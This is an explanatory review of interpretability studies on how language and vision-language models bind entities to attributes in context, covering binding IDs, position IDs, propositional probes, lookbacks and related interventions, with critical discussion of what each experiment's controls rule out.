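Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to study when such labels develop. Each input had five tokens: an entity, its attribute, a second entity, its attribute, and one of the entities again. The network had to output the repeated entity's attribute. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network could not rely on learned associations between entities and attributes.

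The researchers intervened at the last token of a question about one of the entities. They averaged the activations there over many questions about the first entity, and separately over many about the second. They then subtracted one average from the activations at that token and added the other. An answer "flipped" if the network now gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages using half of the entities and tested the intervention on the other half, so it could not work by encoding the identity of particular entities.

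In a transformer with the same design as GPT-2 small, only 23% of the answers flipped with a vocabulary of five tokens. The rate was at or near 100% for all the larger vocabularies, including 100% with about 20,000 tokens. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data make a network more likely to develop abstract labels.

The rate also fell when more tokens had fixed roles, from 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute to 44% when every token was always one or the other in training. This makes it harder to apply the result to language models, because names and countries in ordinary text also have fairly regular roles. In these experiments, Li and Webb measure flips on inputs that reverse the trained roles, so some of the drop may reflect the network's difficulty with unfamiliar inputs rather than the lack of a label.

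Answers also flipped 100% of the time in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention. Li and Webb take this as evidence that binding IDs do not depend on the transformer's design. But this network joins all five tokens into one long vector, with no separate activation for an entity or an attribute, and the researchers changed the whole vector. The result shows that the network has a general way to switch from one attribute to the other, but not that it attaches matching labels to entities and attributes.

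A similar doubt applies to the transformer. The first attribute was always the second token and the second attribute was always the fourth, so the intervention might have switched an internal signal from "use the second token" to "use the fourth token". Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange is a stronger test because it changes both sides of the match, while Li and Webb changed only the activation that selects the answer.

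Li and Webb found separate stages in the transformer. They swapped the positions of the two pairs while keeping the correct answer the same, and used activation patching to find attention heads that tracked the relevant pair's position. Two heads in the first layer stood out. The heads that then retrieved the attribute were spread mainly across the third to seventh layers.

In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks to complete three-token patterns of the form ABA or ABB after seeing one example. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy on new inputs while an intervention on its representation of the pattern flipped none of its answers. The interventions began to work only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb believe the network first relied on simple statistics of the tokens. A much smaller, two-layer transformer took longer to learn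 the task, but as soon as it had, interventions flipped 96% of its answers. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore have different mechanisms, and a network can change its mechanism while its accuracy stays high.

### Binding objects in a picture to words in a text

Most vision-language models use a vision encoder to turn a picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) tests whether binding IDs can link objects in the picture to words in the text, using the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

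In one example, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube. According to the text, the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model is asked what the sphere contains. To answer, it has to connect the sphere in the picture to the words "green object" in the text, and those words to item P.

Saravanan and colleagues first replaced the activations for one object with those for an object from another picture, such as a yellow cone. When they asked about the cone, the model gave item P about 45 times the probability of the other item in the text (geometric mean), even though the text still said that P was in the green object. The link to the item therefore no longer depended on colour once the model had processed the picture and the text.

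They then estimated the difference between the two labels using separate shapes, colours and items, and applied it to new pictures and texts. Each accuracy below is the share of answers that fit the original picture and text.

| Labels exchanged | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| objects | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| items | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| objects and items | 1.00 | 0.95 |
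| objects, items and colour words | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The objects and items behaved like the names and countries in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, and random vectors again had no effect. The researchers estimated the difference vectors on other shapes, colours and items, so the vectors cannot have worked by encoding the particular objects in the test.

The evidence about the colour words is weaker. Saravanan and colleagues propose that the colour word has the same binding ID as the object and the item. They expected that swapping the colour words' binding IDs would have no effect, because the object and the item would still match. But the swap would also have no effect if the colour words had no binding IDs, or if the model had stopped using them by that point.

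Each object covered a square of 5 by 5 tokens in each of two versions of the picture. The interventions worked best when they also included three more tokens on every side, for a total of 121 tokens in each version instead of 25. Most of the changed tokens then showed the area around the object, so the relevant information may extend beyond the object itself. The objects also occupied fixed positions, so their labels might just have been their locations.

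### Location as the label

Assouel and colleagues found more direct evidence that location can serve as the label in another open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of the object with a particular shape. They propose that the model first finds that object's location and then uses the location to retrieve the colour. They call the representation of the location a position ID.

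To test whether the model finds an object's colour by its location, they used a mean intervention on the attention keys of the image tokens. They averaged the difference between the keys at two locations over many images, added it to the keys of one object, and subtracted it from the keys of the other. If the model does use location, its attention should then go to the wrong object. When applied to layers 21–28, the intervention made the model give the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. It was much less effective when applied to earlier layers or to all layers at once.

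Another experiment separated location from colour at the last token of an incomplete caption. The caption described one of two objects, and the model had to describe the other. Assouel and colleagues copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a run in which the two objects had swapped places, so the missing object was the same but its location was different. Copying some heads' outputs, mostly in layers 18–21, made the model favour the object at the copied location. When the researchers instead kept the locations the same and changed the missing object, copying the outputs of heads in layers 21–27 made the model favour the colour from the other image. The model therefore seems to select a location first and then retrieve the features there.

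Position IDs might also explain some binding errors. They were weaker in images where many objects shared colours and shapes, and models also make more mistakes on these images. Assouel and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token of the caption with an average from images that had more distinct objects and the missing object at the same location.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after replacement |
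|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 by 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Assouel and colleagues conclude that weak position IDs are a key cause of the errors. The result supports this, but the replacement also gave the model the correct location of the missing object, which would probably have improved accuracy somewhat even if the errors had another cause. The experiment shows more clearly that the later layers can often retrieve the right features once they have the right location.

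They leave open why shared features weaken the position IDs. Perhaps the model's attention spreads over several objects that share a feature and mixes their locations.

### What the label is made of

In vision-language models, much of the information about location or order seems to come from the vision encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models using pictures of three objects in a row or column. They trained linear probes on the image tokens that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The probes identified an object's place in the row or column almost perfectly. Their predictions for background tokens were also consistent, forming strips aligned with the nearby objects. This is consistent with the fact that Saravanan and colleagues had to change tokens around each object.

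Cui and colleagues also found that the language model adds information about order at the object tokens. They conclude that this information is secondary and matters mainly when the vision encoder's information is weak or missing. On photographs with varied objects, strengthening the vision encoder's spatial signal across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' errors. The information that links an object to its features can therefore be spread across the image, whereas the original binding ID hypothesis places it at the tokens for the linked items.

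The label may also depend on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models on texts with up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while one also trained on images mostly matched the content of the words. A mean intervention cannot show whether a model uses position or content, because it averages everything that differs consistently between the first pair and the second. In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, the pairs also differ in their place in the list, so the binding ID could be an order index, a record of which item came first or second.

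The texts were also short and followed fixed templates, with only two or three pairs and mostly one-token names and attributes. A model may retrieve items differently from a longer list. In ordinary prose, a writer may call Alice "she" or "the engineer", describe her over several sentences, and later move her to another country. The experiments do not test whether the model would give every mention of Alice the same label, or how it would change the label when she moved. An intervention can also produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

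## Finding the binding subspace and telling binding from list order

Finding the binding subspace would let a researcher take the activations at "Alice" and "France" from a new text and work out whether they belong together. A mean intervention can exchange two binding IDs, but it does not allow this. If all binding vectors lie in a few directions, comparing two activations along those directions should show which country goes with which person, without querying the model. This would be most useful when the model's answers do not reflect what it has represented.

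But in most test texts the pairs also differ in list position, so directions that separate the pairs may encode only list order.

### Making new tags from old ones

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether combinations of binding vectors also work as tags. They used texts with three pairs to estimate how the second and third pairs' vectors differ from the first pair's. Adding multiples of these two differences gives a plane of possible tags, including ones the model never produced for any of the three pairs.

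As in their test of vectors from other tasks, they then gave both pairs in a new text the same label, which reduced accuracy to chance. They picked two points in the plane and added the vectors for one point to the first name and its country, and the vectors for the other to the second name and its country. If the model could then answer correctly again, the two points worked as tags.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two points were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for negative multiples and for points well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. The model, LLaMA-13B, therefore seems able to use a continuous range of tags, as long as they are far enough apart to distinguish. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the tags, because the dot product of a query and a key can measure how similar two tags are.

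These results do not show what the plane encodes. If the model stored each pair's place in the list as a number on a scale, values between and beyond the original places could also work as tags, and values close together would be hard to tell apart.

### Stepping through a list of boxes

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction that behaves much like such a scale. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in this ending from 1,000 texts. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each layer.

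In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction by the box's place in the list, whatever its letter was. PCA found this direction without any information about the order of the boxes. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

They then moved the activation at "Z" along this direction in equal steps, without changing the text. The table shows the model's answers for the list that begins with the coffee.

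| Steps | Answer | Object at that place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | map | coat |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

Dai and colleagues explain the repeated "map" and the missing "coat" by the range of values that each place covers, since a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over one. On average, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place. The same happened with five other kinds of list, such as "The bean is sold by person Alex". This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to select an answer, because random damage to the activation would not make the model go through the objects in order.

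However, the researchers collected and changed activations only in the question, after the model had read the list. So the experiment shows how the model specifies which object to retrieve, but not how it first bound the coffee to Box Z.

### What the controls exclude

In a list with one object per box, the third box always contains the third object, so the order index (rank in the list) coincides with the binding ID. Both also rise with token position. Dai and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using several altered texts.

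One set of texts had filler words such as "I will find out that" before the list. Longer filler moves every box to a later token without changing its rank. Values along the direction correlated strongly with rank and hardly at all with filler length, which rules out absolute token position as what the direction encodes. The direction could still encode relative position, because the filler moves the whole list together.

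Another set of texts repeated a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", before the rest of the list. The researchers varied the number of repeats so that the second distinct box in one text and the third distinct box in another had the same token position. Both boxes were also in the third statement of their texts. PCA still found a direction along which the boxes were ordered by rank, so the direction can't simply reflect statement position. However, the texts differed in how often the fixed statement occurred, which might contribute to the pattern.

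They also inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first object and box. If a step along the direction moved the model's search forward by a fixed number of tokens, the search should now land on an "ah", but the steps still produced the objects in order.

These three controls test only position, so they do not rule out rank. A fourth used texts that do not place the objects in the boxes. They mention an apple, then a Box E "somewhere else", and then a bell and a Box F that are scattered around. If the direction encoded only binding, the correlation between the values for objects and boxes should have disappeared, but it was only slightly lower than in ordinary lists. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction primarily encodes order. The model may still loosely link an apple and a box mentioned together, but this would hardly explain why the correlation remained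 almost as strong.

Another experiment placed seven objects in two, three or five boxes. In one pattern, the first box held three objects and the second and third held two each, so the sixth object was in the third box and its rank did not match its box's rank. Objects were still generally closer to their own box than to other boxes along the direction, and distance along it identified object-box pairs better than distance along any other principal component.

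This could mean that an object takes on the rank of its box. But each object still appeared in the same statement as its box, and the boxes came in order, so a scale that ran from the beginning of the list to the end would also put the last objects near the last box.

### A list in which order and pairing differ

A better test would use a text like this one:

"Alice has the red ticket, Bob has the blue ticket and Carol has the green ticket. The green ticket is for Italy, the red ticket is for France and the blue ticket is for Thailand."

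Alice's ticket is for France, Bob's is for Thailand and Carol's is for Italy. No person has the same rank as their country, and no person appears in the same statement as a country. There are at least three possibilities for what a supposed binding subspace encodes:

- **Rank alone.** Each item has a value for its own rank among items of its kind. Italy has the value for "first" because it is the first country.
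- **Inherited rank.** Each country has the value for the rank of its person. Italy has the value for "third" because Carol is the third person.
- **An unordered label.** Italy and Carol share a label that has nothing to do with rank.

Suppose the model finds a person's country by looking for the closest value in this subspace.

| | Rank alone | Inherited rank | Unordered label |
|---|---|---|---|
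| Person whose value matches Italy's | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| Answer for Alice | Italy | France | France |
| Answer for Alice after changing her value from "first" to "second" | France | Thailand | no clear prediction |

If the countries came in the order France, Thailand, Italy, the first two hypotheses would make the same predictions for every row, and the third would match them on the first two rows. An inherited rank is both an order index and a binding ID, so evidence that a subspace encodes order does not by itself show that it has no role in binding.

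The model might also answer correctly from information outside the subspace, so the test needs to swap the subspace components of Italy and France. If the model uses these components to match people with countries, it should then pair Alice with Italy and Carol with France. If the components encode rank alone and the model doesn't use them, its answers should stay the same. If all six orders of the three countries appear equally often, a strategy based on rank would be right a third of the time.

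None of the experiments here uses this exact list, but some of the later ones also separate order from pairing.

### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for directions in which a name and its attribute match, rather than directions in which activations vary most. They used Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 5,120-dimensional activations.

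They started from short texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They set the binding tags of both pairs to the midpoint between the two, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a vector x to John's activation and subtracted it from Mary's, and added a vector y to Spain's activation and subtracted it from Singapore's. F(x, y) is the probability the model gives to the correct country, averaged over the questions of where John lives and where Mary lives. It is 0.5 when x and y are both zero, and it should rise only if x and y give each person a tag that matches the right country.

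To find such pairs of directions, Feng and colleagues calculated how the effect of a small change in each coordinate of x depends on each coordinate of y. These second derivatives form a matrix called a Hessian. Suppose F(x, y) = 0.5 + 0.3x₁y₁, where x₁ and y₁ are the first coordinates. Changing only the names or only the countries leaves F at 0.5, because one factor is still zero. The second derivative is 0.3 for x₁ with y₁ and zero for every other combination, so the matrix's only nonzero entry identifies the one direction that creates a match. In the real matrix, they used singular value decomposition to rank the directions by the size of their effect.

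The top 50 directions were enough to exchange pairings. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers swapped the components of two people's activations in this subspace and asked about all three people. The swaps worked for every combination, even though the Hessian came from texts with only two pairs. Swaps in random subspaces of any size failed. When the researchers instead trained a subspace to make swaps succeed, it worked for the first two people but not for the second and third, probably because the training had overfit the two-pair texts.

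To extract facts from a text, the researchers then combined the subspace with four simple classifiers that detect names, countries, foods and occupations in the activations at individual tokens. For each country, food or occupation, the method picks the name whose activation is most similar in the binding subspace. It can turn "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." into one fact about each person without asking the model a question.

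They trained the classifiers on simple templates with six facts about two people. For the tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the facts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The score in the table is the number of facts that appear in both the extracted list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a method finds all the right words but pairs only half of them correctly, it gets three of the six facts right. The two lists then contain nine different facts in total, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33.

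| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes | Probes with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

With a random subspace, the scores are about what guessing the pairings would give, so the correct pairings come from the binding subspace and not from the classifiers. The probes got all six facts right in 97% of the templates, 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories, compared with 100%, 93% and 40% when the researchers asked the model. Some of these errors were unrelated to binding. For example, the food classifier found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

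Feng and colleagues also tested the probes where the model's answers did not fit the text. Instructing the model, before the text, to answer the opposite lowered its own scores to about 0.5 but hardly affected the probes. This is not very surprising, since a model has to represent the text correctly to give the opposite of the right answer. When they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, its own score fell to zero, but the probes still scored 0.68. The model therefore seems to have kept many of the correct pairings in its activations.

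### Does the subspace follow order or pairing?

The results so far could still come from an order index. To check this, Feng and colleagues compared activations across texts that arranged the facts differently. Adding long phrases between a name and its country did not reduce the probes' accuracy, so distance in the text does not explain the results. In a sentence that named both people before either country, activations still grouped by person. This rules out sentence boundaries as the explanation, but not list order, because the countries came in the same order as the people.

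A more informative example introduced Greg and then Laura, and continued, "The latter likes cheese, whereas the former likes spinach." Although "the latter" comes before "the former" in this sentence, its activation was similar to Laura's, not Greg's. A code for rank alone would have matched "the latter" with Greg, because both came first. The evidence is limited to similarity plots for example texts, so it does not show how often the subspace behaves this way.

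Feng and colleagues also tested the probes on texts that presented the information in different orders. The probes did well with every order except a nested one, and the researchers conclude that order partly affects the subspace. They also note that the model answered less reliably when the order was unusual, so its own representation of the pairings may depend partly on order.

With three people, the similarity measure barely distinguished the second person from the third, although swapping their components exchanged their countries. Some of the 50 directions may therefore be unrelated to binding and add noise to the comparison.

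The most useful texts for separating order from pairing are those Feng and colleagues designed to study gender stereotypes. In one of them, the first two sentences place a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada. The last two say that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. As in the ticket example, the occupation and the gender are in different sentences, and the model has to connect them through something else, here the country. The researchers swapped the last two sentences in half of the texts, so matching the first gender with the first occupation would be right only half the time.

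Feng and colleagues compared the model's answers with the similarity between the occupation and each gender in the binding subspace. Both were more accurate when the text agreed with the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the subspace. They suggest that stereotypes affect both how the model forms pairings and how it answers questions about them. The subspace may contain some stored associations, such as one between "nurse" and "female", as well as the pairings in the text.

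### A grid of entities and relations

A single label per person is not enough when a text gives several facts of the same kind about each person. For example, a text might say "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and then "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". To find where Jose lives now, a model has to distinguish Berlin from Perm, which is linked to Sean, and from Austin, which is also linked to Jose but as his birthplace.

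*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Sean is entity 1 and Jose is entity 2. Being born in a city is relation 1 and living there is relation 2. Berlin, where Jose lives, therefore belongs in cell (2, 2) of a grid, and Austin, where he was born, belongs in cell (2, 1).

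They looked for this grid in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in the activations that vary most closely with known labels. The labels were the two indices of each attribute, and the activations came from layer 15. Between two and five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly, and plotting the activations along the first two produced a rough grid. Unlike PCA, partial least squares takes the indices as input, so it is fitted to find order from the start.

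To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The model has to work out from the example that the question is about where people live now, then find Jose's city. This makes it harder to answer by copying words that follow a familiar phrase.

The researchers gradually moved the activation at an attribute, such as "Berlin", towards 10,000 points in the subspace. The attribute's score as an answer was highest when the activation was in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. When they shifted the relation index at the example's attribute, the score for the original answer fell and the score for the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Shifting the entity index had a similar effect. Larger disturbances along the subspace made the models much less accurate, while the same procedure with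 a random subspace had little or no effect.

They also changed the order of the facts about the second and third people, but not the first. A predictor trained on the original texts still accounted for about 80% of the variation in the relation indices on the shuffled texts. It should have failed if the index recorded only the order of facts within each person's description, so the index mostly follows the relation, not the fact's position.

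But the subspace also encodes some of the relations' meaning. In texts where a person "works as" one thing, "serves as" another, and "hates being" a third, attributes with similar relations had similar values in the subspace. A fact could therefore keep its value after shuffling because of what its relation means, even if the subspace had no index for when the text introduced that relation.

A predictor trained on one subject, such as cities, often did poorly on another. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by adding the average difference between the activations for the two subjects. However, they calculated a separate difference for each cell, which by design moves each cell's average activation to the right place. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that different subjects share one grid. In a set of real documents, they found signs of the grid only when the documents resembled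 the training texts.

Dai and colleagues then applied their method to the texts about occupations and gender. They used the activation at a word such as "female" to predict which of the two people it described. They were right in 95% of the texts that agreed with the stereotype and 94% of those that contradicted it. Stored associations between occupations and genders can explain little of this result, because they would have made the predictions much less accurate for the texts that contradicted the stereotype.

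List order cannot explain the result either if, as they report, they used the same set-up as Feng and colleagues. In half of the texts, the last two sentences are swapped, so "female" is the first gender mentioned but still describes the second person. A code for list rank alone would always give the wrong index in these texts, while a rank inherited from the person described would give the right one. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that a subspace with ordered values can also encode pairings, although the texts contain only two people and the result comes from decoding, not from an intervention.

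Both accuracies are higher than those Feng and colleagues reported for their similarity measure, but they used an older model, so the newer method is not necessarily better.

### Matching order and words in attention

All the methods above look for binding in the activations that pass between layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the queries and keys that attention heads compare. If a head finds the right item by matching tags, the tags should affect the dot product of its queries and keys.

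The method compares keys that match the query in one feature with keys that don't, keeping everything else the same. Suppose queries and keys each have one coordinate for order and one for the word, each equal to 1 or −1. The first key has the same order and word as the query, and the second has the opposite order but the same word. Over many examples, the product of the query's and first key's order coordinates averages 1, as does the product of their word coordinates. For the second key, the averages are −1 for order and 1 for the word. Subtracting the second key's averages from the first key's leaves 2 for order and 0 for the word, so only the feature that differed remains.

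The researchers compute two matrices by averaging the products of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, then subtract one from the other. Singular value decomposition of the difference gives the feature's directions in both queries and keys, and an estimate of how many there are. They first checked the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data with known features. It found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. Otherwise, the head packed the features into overlapping dimensions and the method's count was wrong.

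They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of nine items in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular item. They kept nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To find the directions for order, they compared the key of the box whose rank matched the item's with the keys of the other boxes. To find the directions related to the item's own word, they used pairs of prompts that asked about different items, such as jam and a pen.

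Lee and colleagues found two or three directions for order and nine or ten for the word. They then exchanged these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Exchanging either the order or the word components moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. So these heads do not rely on order alone to find a box. Lee and colleagues also divided the heads' attention scores into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder. The remainder shows that other, unidentified features also affect the scores.

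Lee and colleagues tested the directions that they attribute to order on items that they had not used to find them, and this showed that the directions do not depend on a particular word such as "jam". The test does not separate order from binding, because in a list with one item per box, the box with the same rank as the jam is also the box that contains the jam. The directions could therefore encode rank alone, an inherited rank or an unordered label.

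Applying the same method to lists like the one with the tickets could distinguish rank from pairing. For a question about Alice, a researcher would compare the key of Italy, which has the same rank as Alice, with the keys of the other countries, then do the same with the key of France, the country on her ticket. If exchanging the components found with France redirected the heads' attention, but exchanging those found with Italy did not, their attention would depend on pairing rather than rank.

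## How a bound item is retrieved

A tag in an activation may play no part in the model's answer. Tang and colleagues found an example in CodeLlama-13B, using texts with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Probes could detect that the jar had been removed using the activations at either "jar" or "2", and were more accurate at "2". But erasing this signal at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again, while erasing it at "2" did not.

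Even if a subspace clearly matches Bob with Thailand, researchers still have to find out how a question about Bob leads the model to Thailand. The model could retrieve the country with the same rank as Bob, retrieve the country linked to the word "Bob", or follow a pointer directly to "Thailand".

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process from the text to the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a simplified version of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. Because Carla filled the cup herself, the model only needs the pairing of the cup with coffee.

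Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. As the model reads the story, it encodes order indices at "Carla" (second person) and "cup" (second container). It copies them to the last token of the group, "coffee", where they serve as an address. The activation there also holds a payload, the information the model may need later. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model puts another copy of their order indices at the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address, and because the two match, attention fetches the payload.

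The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question. It first uses the pointer for Carla and the cup to fetch the drink's order index, "second". It then uses "second" as a new pointer to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because the question comes after the story, so it helps to store each fact where the model can retrieve it for whatever question follows.

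The main evidence comes from a second story that reverses the order of the people and containers and changes the drinks. Carla now comes first, and her cup contains tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original prompt. When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea", so by then the activation held the answer itself. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activation must have held something like "first drink". If it had held Carla's name, the model would still have output "coffee".

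To find the addresses, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences without changing any words. They then copied the activation at each drink into the original story, which gave "beer" the order information of the second sentence and "coffee" that of the first. In layers 33–38, this made the model answer "beer" when asked about Carla. Changing the order information at the people and containers in layers 20–34 also switched the answer, but only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the change reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched. Feng and Steinhardt likewise found that the model returned to its original answers when they exchanged the labels of both names and countries.

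Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, all with two people and two containers. With only two of each, "second" also means "last" and "not first", so the results don't show how well order indices work in a longer list.

### Position, word and pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item, such as "tea" when a list includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?"

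With the positional mechanism, the model finds the position of the group containing Tim and retrieves the drink or food from the group at that position. With the lexical mechanism, it uses the word "Tim" to retrieve whatever the list pairs with it. This is still an in-context binding, unlike the lexical encoding of "hot dog". With the reflexive mechanism, the last token holds a pointer to "tea", which the model uses to find "tea" in the text.

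A model can't produce a pointer to "tea" until it has identified tea as the answer, but a pointer to "Tim" helps it answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" The model can copy this pointer forward from "Tim" to "tea". When "tea" occurs again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the first "tea" and uses it to find "Tim". It can't search for a name labelled "tea", because attention only reads earlier tokens and the activation at "Tim" therefore contains nothing about the later word "tea".

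Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8–12 reduced accuracy to 6% on questions whose answer comes first in its group. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% even when they blocked attention from the queried word to every item in the list at all layers. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this step, because the queried word is already in the question.

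To tell the mechanisms apart, they used pairs of lists like these:

| Place | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

Researchers copied the activation at the last token of a second prompt into the model's run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the model uses from that activation.

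| Mechanism | What the model uses | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| (no effect) | nothing from the copied activation | tea |

### A pointer or the answer itself

The answer "pie" has another possible explanation. It is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the model might already have retrieved it, in which case the copied activation would contain the answer itself.

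Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second list so that Ann loves cod, which the original list doesn't mention. If the copied activation contained the answer itself, the model should output "cod", but if it contained a pointer, the pointer should have nothing to point to. Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The second result rules out the possibility that the model simply avoids words missing from the text.

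In another test, they kept the answer in the original list but blocked attention to it from the last token. Blocking attention at the usual layer stopped the model from producing the answer that the pointer indicated, but blocking it one layer later made no difference. These tests are good evidence that the model still has to find the item in the text, although they don't show what the pointer consists of.

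### Lists of twenty groups

The study used ten tasks and nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and two of the models on all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups.

When the copied activation pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first. Many other answers didn't exactly match any of the three mechanisms' predictions but were close to the positional one, so position seems to narrow the search in the middle of a list to a few neighbouring groups. Probes likewise separated the first and last groups easily but confused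 those in the middle.

The 20% comes from an experiment in which the mechanisms point to different items. In an ordinary list they all point to the same item, so the result does not mean that models usually fail in the middle of a list. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same item as either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism, the model consistently chose that item.

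Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula to predict the effect of copying an activation. Let p, l and r be the places in the list to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score for the item in group i is

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism. In the example above, p is 2, l is 1 and r is 3. "Jam" gets the peak of the bell curve. "Ale" and "pie" each get the bonus for their own mechanism. They also get part of the curve because they are next to "jam", while "tea" gets only the tail. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

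The researchers collected 150 examples for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, genres and instruments.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
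|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The average of 0.95, which the paper describes as 95% agreement, is a Jensen–Shannon similarity. This measure is 1 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no possible answer in common, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of answers correctly. Since the comparison here is between averages, it also doesn't show how well the formula predicts the answer to a single prompt.

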